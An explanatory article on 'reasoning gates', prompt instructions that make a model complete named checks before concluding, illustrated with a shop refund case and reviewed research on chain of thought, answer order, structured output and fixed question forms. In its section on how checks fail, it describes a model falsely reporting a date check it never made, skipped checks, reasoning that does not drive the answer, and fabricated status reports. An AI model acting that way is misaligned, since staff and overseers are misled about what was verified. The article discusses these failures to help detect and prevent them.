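# Step-by-Step Reasoning Gates in Prompts: Effects on Skipped Checks, Accuracy and Overconfidence

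## What a reasoning gate is and what it is meant to prevent

A reasoning gate is an instruction that makes a language model complete named checks or a specific piece of analysis before it gives its conclusion. Businesses put gates in the prompt (the text a model receives before it starts to write) when a hasty answer would cost them something, such as a refund paid against policy. They expect that a model that must write down the purchase date before recommending a refund will take that date into account. This can fail in several ways, and someone who reads only the finished reply will miss most of them.

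### Written text as working memory

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, define a language model as a model that estimates the probability distribution over text. In practice it works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes all the text in front of it, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and starts again with a text that is now one token longer. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, in which the bar reads "given":

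P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

As a model writes, its own words become part of its input, along with the user's. Writing steps before answering therefore changes the distribution the answer is drawn from, from P(answer | request) to P(answer | request, steps), and the two can be quite different. Kojima and colleagues used this in their method, which first sent the model a question and collected its reasoning, then sent a second prompt containing the question, that reasoning, and a phrase to begin the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer is".

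A model can also do only a limited amount of work for each token. Nearly all leading systems use the Transformer design, in which information passes up through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

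OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022), a guide for developers who used its GPT-3 models, compares step-by-step reasoning to multiplying 13 by 17 with pen and paper, which most people can do even though few see the answer at once. Its test question describes a juggler with 16 balls, half of which are golf balls, and asks how many golf balls are blue if half of them are. When the question stood alone, the model answered 8. When the answer began with "Let's think step by step", the model first worked out that there were 8 golf balls and then correctly answered 4.

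The earlier text can influence the answer, but it may not. Comparing 34 days with a limit of 30 takes so little computation that a current model hardly needs to write out the steps. On a task like that, a gate helps mainly by getting the model to write down the 34.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

The intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked solutions in the prompt were enough to make a large model write one. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the prompt shows that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt gave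 only Roger's final answer, but with the worked solution included, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. When the team moved the reasoning to after the answer, the model did about as well as with no reasoning, which is the basic case for putting a gate before the recommendation.

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Nye and colleagues had tried an earlier version of this idea, in which models wrote intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for tasks that involve programs. Kojima and colleagues later dropped the worked examples and found that the single sentence "Let's think step by step" got models to write similar text on many kinds of puzzle.

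Both methods required someone to ask for the reasoning, whereas a reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought by default. OpenAI introduced one, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), having trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described such training much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek added together two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said, yet the replies grew longer during training and came to include verification and second attempts, which DeepSeek had not explicitly taught. The template is the simplest form of reasoning gate, and its format reward could confirm only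 that the model had put its text between the right tags.

Reasoning is now hard to switch off. According to OpenAI's current guide to its reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers cannot disable thinking either, and in Anthropic's tests a prompt line asking for a direct answer did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, from the time of the older o3 and o4-mini models, already called "think step by step" unnecessary for reasoning models and sometimes a hindrance. Because the model will probably reason anyway, a gate has a narrower purpose than it had in 2022, which is to specify what the reasoning has to cover.

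### A refund request, with and without a gate

A shop might use a model to advise its staff on refunds. Its policy allows a refund only if the customer bought the item no more than 30 days ago, the item is in resalable condition, and the shop has not already refunded the order. The model can look up purchase dates and past refunds in the order system and read the returns desk's inspection notes. A customer writes that she bought some headphones "about a month ago", has barely used them and would like her money back. The order system shows that she bought them 34 days ago, so the model should recommend refusing the refund.

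Without a gate, the prompt might read:

> You advise our staff on refunds. We refund items that the customer bought within the last 30 days, that are in resalable condition, and that we have not refunded before. Read the customer's message and recommend approval or refusal.

With a gate, the last sentence gives way to something longer:

> Before you recommend anything, write down (1) the purchase date in the order system and the number of days since then, (2) the condition given in the inspection note, and (3) any earlier refund on this order. If you cannot establish one of these, say which. Then recommend approval or refusal, and state how confident you are.

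Both prompts contain the whole policy. With the first, the model may well query the order system without being told to, but it may also treat "about a month" as close enough and approve. The second makes the model write something about the date before it writes "approve" or "refuse".

### Four ways the check can fail

The plainest failure is a missing check. The reply covers the headphones' condition and the refund history but recommends approval without mentioning the date. This is a skipped check unless the model reported the omission. An admission such as "I could not open the order record" is different because it gives the staff something to act on. To measure skipped checks, an evaluator counts the required checks that have neither a result nor an admission in the reply or the record of the model's actions.

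A reply can also contain the line "Purchase date checked, within 30 days" when the model never queried the order system. This false report looks the same as a real one, but the log of tool calls, which are the model's requests to outside software, exposes it. If the log shows no query to the order system, the model cannot have based its claim on the order record. Marking the final recommendation right or wrong is a poor substitute for checking the log, because a model that invented the date check would still have been marked right if the customer had bought the headphones 12 days ago.

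The model may also look up the date, correctly write "34 days since purchase", and still recommend approval. Staff can catch this error by applying the policy to the written findings and comparing the result with the recommendation. But they cannot tell by reading whether a recommendation that agrees with the finding depends on it. For example, the model might write 34 days and refuse, when it would have refused at 12 days too. To test for this, Korbak and colleagues suggest altering the chain of thought and checking whether the final output changes. An evaluator would replace 34 with 12 in the model's own text, let the model finish, and repeat this over many cases. Where the recommendation does not change, the date line was a decorative step. Editing only that line tests whether the written step matters, while editing the order record as well tests whether the date matters at all. The extent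 to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer is called faithfulness.

A model's confidence can be unjustified even when its recommendation is right. For example, it may write that it is 95% sure the headphones qualify for a refund without having opened the inspection note. One case can't show whether 95% is accurate, because even a well-calibrated model would be wrong one time in twenty at that confidence. Measuring overconfidence requires many refund requests with known correct answers. If the model's stated confidence averages 95% and it gets 80 out of 100 requests right, its overconfidence gap is 15 percentage points.

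### Three strengths of gate

The weakest gate is a general request to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message when a task needs more thought. This sentence names no check, so the model can follow it without ever considering the purchase date. It doesn't guarantee any thinking either, because Anthropic's models decide for each request whether to think, and Anthropic warns that no effort level ensures that they will. Raising the effort setting does lead to more checking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding tool, explains that the setting controls how many files the model reads and how much it verifies. But the setting does not let the operator choose which files or facts the model checks. The operator can't always find out afterwards either, because OpenAI, for example,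 does not return its models' raw reasoning.

A fixed list of questions is stronger because it leaves a visible gap when the model skips one. The shop's second prompt uses such a list, and OpenAI's 2022 guide has a similar prompt, in which the model has to decide whether the buyer of a Toyota Prius Prime in 2021 can claim a federal tax credit. It must go through the tax authority's criteria one at a time and write yes, no or "N/A" beside each before answering. For a car bought before 2022, one criterion is that the manufacturer has sold fewer than 200,000 qualifying vehicles. OpenAI presents the sample reply as a success, but the reply has no line for this criterion and still concludes that the car meets all of them. That conclusion may well be correct, since the guidance names only Tesla and GM as over the threshold. The model also gives the car's weight as under the limit without looking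 it up.

The wording of the list matters more on recent models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions to transcribe or explain the model's internal reasoning can trigger a refusal. A gate that asks for findings, such as a date and a number of days, is safer. To prevent false reports, the guide also provides an instruction for the model to audit each claim against a tool result from the session before reporting progress, and to say so if anything remains unverified. Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its own tests, though the guide gives no figures. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests a looser prompt, which tells the model to check that its work fully satisfies the request before ending its turn. With all of these instructions, the model itself still decides whether it has complied.

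A program-enforced gate takes that decision away from the model. The shop's software could block any recommendation until the log contains a query for this order, and it could do the subtraction itself. OpenAI's 2022 guide describes an early step in this direction by Creswell and colleagues, who added a separate "halter" model. After each inference, the halter judged whether the reasoning was sufficient to answer the question, and if it never judged it sufficient, the system gave no answer. The halter was itself a language model, so its judgement could be wrong too. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* gives an example of models working together in a similarly fixed order to handle returns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sort through the order details and identify the return policy before a reasoning model, o3-mini, decides whether the policy allows the return.

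Developers cannot always force a lookup by changing a setting. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error if a developer tries to force a tool call. The shop would have to run the query in its own code and paste the result into the prompt, or withhold the refund until the log showed a query. Either method would ensure that the purchase date was looked up. The inspection note is harder, because a program can confirm that the model opened it but cannot easily tell whether "light scratches on the left ear cup" counts as resalable.

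## How writing steps before the answer changes the answer

Written steps act as working memory for a model. They also become part of the text that the answer has to continue. This can do harm as well as good, because a wrong step influences the answer just as a right one does.

### A fixed number of layers for every token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, L, however hard the question is. A calculation in which each step needs the previous result can therefore run through at most L layers before the model picks a token. Each token it writes lets the calculation continue from the first layer again, so a model that writes T tokens before its answer can chain together up to (T + 1) × L layers of computation.

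Tracking objects that change places shows the difference. Five cups in a row hold the letters A to E, and the model has to name the letter in the second cup after three swaps:

> Start: A B C D E
>
> Swap cups 1 and 3: C B A D E
>
> Swap cups 3 and 5: C B E D A
>
> Swap cups 5 and 2: C A E D B

The model needs only the previous line and one instruction to write each new line. If it answers immediately, it must follow the A from the first cup to the third, the fifth and then the second in a single pass. Three swaps are easy enough, but longer lists take more work, and the number of layers is fixed. Even if the layers combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, 8 swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten.

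Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers from scratch on a version of this puzzle in which each instruction rearranges all five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved it well. The models that wrote no steps had also seen those arrangements in training, as extra labels to predict, so the gain came from being able to build on the written steps rather than from extra information about the task. The models could handle reasonably long inputs without any steps on a task that suits parallel work, adding up numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7.

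How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of growing length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
| About log n (ten steps for 1,000 tokens, say) | Little more; still not whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
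| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the upper rows rest on standard but unproved conjectures about computation. In a similar result, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Each written token records the output of one gate, and the model reads the two earlier values that the next gate needs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results still put transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

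These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. They also don't give a number of swaps at which a particular model must fail, and a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle quite a long list of them.

The tokens also have to contain some of the reasoning. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. Most refund checks need too little calculation for this to matter, but the amount of a refund can take several steps to work out: the sale price, less a voucher, less a restocking fee, less whatever the shop has already paid back. A gate that requires the model to write each figure gives it results to build on, which a gate that requires only the words "amount checked" does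 not.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model that mistakenly writes "24 days since purchase" instead of 34 will carry the error into everything that follows. This dependence on earlier text also explains why Wei and colleagues saw little benefit from reasoning that came after the answer. In that order, the model draws its answer from P(answer | request), then its reasons from P(reasons | request, answer). The answer may well shape the reasons, but it is already fixed by the time the model writes them.

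In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small conventional language model, three sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems, and had it write either its reasoning or its answer first. Putting the answer first cut its accuracy by 22% to 67% in relative terms. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it got only about 23% right when it answered first.

They repeated the test on LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked reply and first fills in the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability, wherever they are in the text. LLaDA's accuracy changed by less than 15%. When the answer came first in the reply, LLaDA settled it after about 10 of 256 steps for a simple sum and after about 203 for the hardest formulas. It got nearly all of the hardest ones wrong. So Qwen's accuracy seems to suffer because it has to commit to an answer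 early, not because of the reply's layout.

An instruction elsewhere in the prompt can make a model give its answer earlier than intended. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive. With a ten-line prompt telling it to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result, the model was right in all 100 trials. When Jo put the same four steps inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

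Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to open with a conclusion. In one reply the model began "Short answer: Walk.", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. But that reply came from a separate manual test and differs from the 20 failures, in which the model never mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little space for four steps. The order of answer and reasons may therefore be only part of the explanation, and Jo tested only one question. Still, a gate that works by itself can fail inside the longer prompt that a business uses.

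Asking a model for reasoning does not ensure that the reasons come before the answer. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 had to produce scores that matched people's judgements. When the prompt added "Let's think step-by-step", the model sometimes gave its reasons after the score and sometimes gave none. Explicitly asking for reasons before the score fixed the order, but the scores then matched people's less well than they had with no reasoning.

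Something similar happened in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), where the open model OLMo2-32B graded hundreds of thousands of short texts. Its grades agreed better with human grades when it gave the score before the explanation. Both tasks call for an overall impression, so there may have been few intermediate results worth writing down.

A model can give different answers depending on whether it writes its reasoning before or after the answer. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) therefore proposed running both orders and treating a mismatch as a sign that at least one answer is wrong. A shop could do this for its more expensive refunds, though each check would require a second call to the model.

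### The order of fields in structured output

Business software often reads a model's reply as JSON, a format made up of named fields. The shop's gate might require separate fields for the purchase date, the days since purchase, the condition, any earlier refund and the recommendation. If a developer moves the recommendation to the top because staff want to see it first, the model has to fill it in before it has written a date. The developer can avoid this by keeping the findings first in the model's reply and having the shop's software reorder the fields for display.

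Tam and colleagues (2024, summarised by Jo) found that strict output formats lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10 to 30%, partly because the model had to fill in answer fields before it had finished reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives a more extreme case. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60% when it could reason freely and 51% when its reply had to be valid JSON with no set fields, a gap that could be chance. A long specification of fields in the prompt lowered its score to 34%. When the researchers forced the model to reply through a function call, which passes values straight to a program, it wrote only the values, with no reasoning, and scored 10%.

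Newer models lose much less accuracy when asked to answer in a set format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, it made 144 comparisons with free-form answers. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and in 72 of those the format lowered accuracy. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, while software that blocked invalid tokens added less. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy or improved when only the prompt asked for the format. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 percentage points on mathematics when software enforced XML, another structured format.

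Lee and colleagues recovered most of the affected models' loss by separating reasoning from formatting. The model either answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, or used its thinking mode before writing the formatted reply. A reasoning model may look up and consider the purchase date before writing the first field, so a recommendation at the top of the record can still depend on that date, though the record alone does not show whether it does.

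### Where written steps raise accuracy

The early successes of chain of thought came largely from arithmetic, and later work suggests that it helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

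Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9% on GSM8K, but there was little or no difference on commonsense and reading comprehension questions. Scores also rose on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, but up to 95% of that gain came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. For questions outside mathematics, the team found no feature that predicted when steps would help.

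To find out why writing out steps helps with mathematics, one study separated making a plan from carrying it out. The model first turned each problem into a short program. It then either gave the answer straight from the program, worked through the program step by step, or handed it to a Python interpreter. Having a plan accounted for only part of the gain, and most of the rest came from working through the plan in writing. Using the interpreter usually gave better results still. A shop should therefore have its own software subtract dates and add up money where possible, and use the model for the parts that need reading.

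Applying a refund policy falls between arithmetic and common sense. The closest match among the 20 datasets is a set of murder mysteries in which the culprit is the person with a motive, the means and an opportunity. A refund similarly needs a recent purchase, a resalable item and no earlier refund. The rule is simple, but the model has to extract each fact from a story. Writing steps first brought moderate gains on these mysteries. That is encouraging for gates, although the models date from 2024 or before and nobody had given them a list of the three conditions to fill in.

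### Tasks that written steps make harder

Writing steps before the answer can also lower accuracy. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases in tasks that people do worse when they think aloud. In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters produced by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% with written steps (guessing would give 50%). On a subset of the task, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly and the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, though this compares two different models. Written steps hardly affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy. In a second task, models had to pick the matching photograph of a face. All six models tested did worse with steps, probably because faces are hard to describe in words.

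The third case of harm looks more like office work. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess, and repeat the list until it got every label right. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, but only the licence plate identified every one. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about 8 out of 10, the score the general rule alone would give. A refund policy with individual exceptions, such as orders for which a manager has already promised a refund, could cause the same problem. The model might reason at length about the 30-day limit and overlook the exception.

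Liu and colleagues got mixed results on three other tasks. On one dataset, writing steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictory statements from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. The team had expected steps to do less harm on these three tasks, partly because models have seen plenty of formal logic and do not share people's memory limits. All six tasks come from research on where thinking in words makes people perform worse, so the results show that steps can do harm but not how often they do.

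Evidence from newer models is also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer had been correct. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about what other people believe, longer reasoning coincided with more failures. Hard questions may have produced both, but limiting the length of the reasoning also helped, which suggests that length caused some of the failures. The models tended to work backwards from the multiple-choice options to a justification, and they did better when they had to reach an answer before matching it to an option. A refund gate can apply this by asking for the findings before mentioning approval or refusal.

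Reasoning can take the place of a check. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model that coordinated other tools did worse with thinking on. In one case, it worked out a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never called the tool that would have done it properly. In another, it concluded that an online document was out of reach without trying to open it. These examples were selected to illustrate failure, and the paper doesn't indicate how common they are, but they are a reason to make a gate require a lookup and not just more thought.

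### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

Most of these experiments compared reasoning with no reasoning. Models today usually reason regardless of the prompt, so a prompt writer is choosing only whether to ask for it. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested what the request adds. They asked each of the 198 doctoral-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per condition. One prompt ended with "Think step by step.", another told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and a third included neither instruction.

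Writing steps before the answer generally raised the average scores of five models without built-in reasoning. Scores improved by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, which could have been due to chance. Requests took 35% to 600% longer. When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 25 trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%.

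A model's average score can rise while its perfect scores become less common, because even one mistake rules out a perfect score. If its chance of getting an easy question right drops from 100% to 98%, its average barely changes, but its chance of 25 correct answers in a row falls to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. Staff in a shop would see different recommendations for identical cases.

The three reasoning models gained very little from the request. Accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell by 3.3% and the share of questions with 25 correct answers fell by 13.1%. Responses took 20 to 80% longer with the request. Many of the models built for direct answers wrote out some reasoning without either instruction, so "think step by step" was often redundant.

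These models are now well out of date, and a more recent study found a problem with the whole method. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting compared with when they only asked it to answer directly. The gain was 16.0 points compared with when they prevented it from reasoning in writing.

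The larger figure measures how much written reasoning helps that model, and the smaller one measures how much it matters whether the prompt asks for steps or for none. Sprague and colleagues checked that the answers to their direct prompts came early in the reply. Meincke and colleagues relied on an instruction to answer directly, which is a fair way to test a prompt but may understate the value of reasoning. Instructions have also become a weak way to prevent reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models may ignore such an instruction, or discard a correct answer they were given and resume reasoning.

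Developers now control the amount of reasoning mainly through an effort setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, which show that raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted the model's average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about two and a half times as many output tokens. However, the survey also found that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The effort setting is still a better way to get more reasoning than a phrase in the prompt, which fits OpenAI's advice to leave "think step by step" out of prompts for reasoning models.

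Two of the experiments suggest that it can help to name the deciding fact in the gate, such as the purchase date in the shop's case, because a model can reason for thousands of tokens without considering it. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the models to match licence plates, reasoning no longer slowed them down on the vehicle task. In the study that preceded Jo's work on long prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question in every trial when the prompt gave it only a role. It got the question right in 17 of 20 trials when the prompt also listed the four steps, which included identifying what the person needs to accomplish. Both results come from models that were not reasoning by default, so a reasoning model might have noticed the licence plate or the missing car without the hint.

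## Gates written as a fixed list of questions

A developer who knows which facts decide a case can give the model a form to fill in before it reaches a conclusion. Each line has a fixed name, such as "days since purchase", and the model supplies the value. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) describe and test such a method in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*. They work at Emcie, which makes Parlant, an open-source framework for building customer-service agents.

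### Leading questions, a reply and a check

The method has up to three phases. The model first answers leading questions, which make it repeat the instructions that matter, pick out the relevant facts and work through any intermediate steps. It then writes its reply. In the optional third phase, it answers set questions about that reply, much as in the earlier Chain-of-Verification method, and writes a new reply if the answers reveal a problem. The prompt lists all the questions as named JSON fields.

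The shop's refund gate might look like this once the model has filled it in:

```
{
  "time_rule": "Refund only if bought no more than 30 days ago",
  "purchase_date_in_order_system": "2 October",
  "date_of_request": "5 November",
  "days_since_purchase": 34,
  "condition_rule": "Refund only if the item is resalable",
  "condition_in_inspection_note": "Light scratches on left ear cup",
  "earlier_refund_rule": "Refund only if not refunded before",
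  "earlier_refund_in_order_system": "None",
  "facts_i_could_not_establish": "None",
  "recommendation": "Refuse: 34 days is over the limit",
  "recommendation_follows_from_findings": true,
  "every_fact_comes_from_a_record": true,
  "revision_needed": false
}
```

The shop's earlier prompt also required the findings. This version adds the rules, which the model must repeat beside each finding, and the three questions after the recommendation. If the model had recommended approval, it could have noticed the conflict when answering the first question and tried again. In Parlant, the model writes the drafts and the checks in a single reply. It may revise up to five times, and the software sends the customer the last draft.

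Parlant uses separate forms for choosing which company guidelines apply, deciding which tools to call, and writing the message. A guideline may call for a single action or apply throughout a conversation. For example, a pizzeria might want its agent to offer a 2-for-1 deal once when a customer orders pizza, but never to recommend pineapple. The form for choosing guidelines therefore makes the model write whether the guideline's condition holds, whether the action is continuous, whether the agent has already done it, and whether anything new calls for doing it again. The model then scores the guideline from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more activates it.

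### Results on 87 customer-service scenarios

Karov and colleagues wrote 87 test scenarios, of which 22 tested only the choice of guidelines and 65 tested the whole process. They ran each scenario five times on OpenAI's GPT-4o with three versions of the prompts. All three contained the same instructions, but one had the model answer directly, one let it reason freely first, and one used the fixed questions. To pass a guideline test, the model had to choose exactly the right set of guidelines. In the other tests, a language model judged most replies against written criteria, such as whether the agent had offered a 10% discount.

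| | No reasoning | Free-form reasoning | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, guideline tests | 70.4% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Success, whole process | 85.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Success, all scenarios | 81.5% | 86.1% | 90.2% |
| Tokens written, choosing guidelines | 48 | 405 | 289 |
| Tokens written, calling tools | 68 | 180 | 550 |
| Tokens written, writing the message | 54 | 330 | 596 |

Reasoning of any kind produced most of the improvement in choosing guidelines. Fixed questions added a further 3.4 points and used 29% fewer tokens than free-form reasoning, because many of the fields take only "true", "false" or a short phrase. For the other two jobs, fixed questions used more tokens than free-form reasoning, about three times as many for calling tools and nearly twice as many for writing messages.

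In most of the scenarios that the agent passed only with the fixed questions, it had to either decide whether to repeat an action, as with the 2-for-1 offer, or avoid inventing a fact or a service. The forms have fields for both problems. For instance, the agent has to list every fact and service in its draft, give the source of each, and state whether that source is in the prompt.

### How much the four-point lead is worth

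The 4.1-point lead over free-form reasoning is about 18 of the 435 runs. Each scenario was run five times, so four scenarios that free-form reasoning always failed and the other method always passed could produce this lead. If all the runs were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, making the lead borderline statistically significant. Runs of the same scenario are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

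The comparison also favoured the fixed questions. All three prompts included the same worked examples, but only the fixed-question prompt included the reasoning for them. The free-form prompt showed just the final response, so the model had no sample of good reasoning to imitate. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 how much such samples can help, and some of the four points may come from them. The form for writing messages also included the cycle of checks and revisions, which the experiment did not test separately. The guideline form has no such cycle, so revision can't explain its lead, but that lead is only about four runs.

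Karov and colleagues build the product and wrote the questions to target its known failures. That is a sensible way to write a form, and they say they took care to keep the questions general. But they also call for tests on scenarios "not used during ARQ development", which suggests they used at least some of these 87 scenarios while writing the questions. The experiment therefore shows that a form can fix failures its designers have already seen, but it is weaker evidence that a form can fix new ones.

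The case for a form over no reasoning at all is stronger, at about 38 runs. However, the experiment used GPT-4o, which does not reason by default, unlike current models. It did not test what the form adds to a model that already reasons, which is what a team today would want to know.

### Restating the rules just before the decision

Karov and colleagues think their method works partly because models recall text near the end of their input better than text further back, and a rule the model has just repeated is very near the end. They also suggest that repeating a rule strengthens the link between the rule and the customer's case in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. They did not test this. *When Thinking Fails*, a 2025 study of how reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, includes traces of models' attention,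 so a test seems feasible.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, while up to six requirements for the form of their answers accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points, which suggests that part of the difficulty in long conversations is finding earlier instructions.

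*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined a formatting instruction with other tasks in a single message. Models followed the instruction 66.7% to 87.8% of the time, and 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt opened with the instruction under a heading in capitals and closed with a reminder. But the version without the reminder also contained an extra writing task. A cleaner comparison, which varied only the reminder in prompts with one to five instructions, found average gains of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. In individual conditions, with ten prompts each, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20.

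Mittal also found that models most often forgot instructions about the end of the reply, such as a required closing phrase. The shop's first gate ended with a request to state confidence, which a model might also drop. A named confidence field would at least make the omission easy to spot.

One general reminder therefore seems to do little when there are several rules. A form repeats each rule next to the fact it applies to, which may work better, but none of these experiments tested that effect on its own. The model can also misquote a rule when copying it, which the shop's software could avoid by printing the exact wording in the form.

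### Domain-specific checks in Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic's *The "think" tool* described a tool that only logs what the model writes. The model can use it to reason between other tool calls, after seeing new information. Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent must follow company policy while serving simulated customers and changing database records.

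For the airline tasks, Anthropic also wrote a prompt with four checks. After getting tool results, the model had to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information it needed, verify that its planned action followed policy, and check the results for errors. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a cancellation, the model checks whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours, what ticket class and insurance they have, and whether they have already flown any part of the trip.

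| Airline tasks | Success on one attempt | Success on all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, no extended thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| "Think" tool alone | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| "Think" tool with named checks | 58.4% | 34.0% |

The article's text gives slightly different figures for one attempt (57.0% with the checks and 37.0% without the tool), but the pattern is the same. Giving the model a place to think added about 7 points, and telling it what to think about added another 18. The checks also made the model much more consistent.

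It isn't clear how much of the 18 points came from the list. The worked examples also spelled out parts of the policy, including baggage allowances and limits on payment methods. Anthropic did not try the same prompt with extended thinking, so its table can't show whether the checks would work without the tool. On the easier retail tasks, the tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without any named checks.

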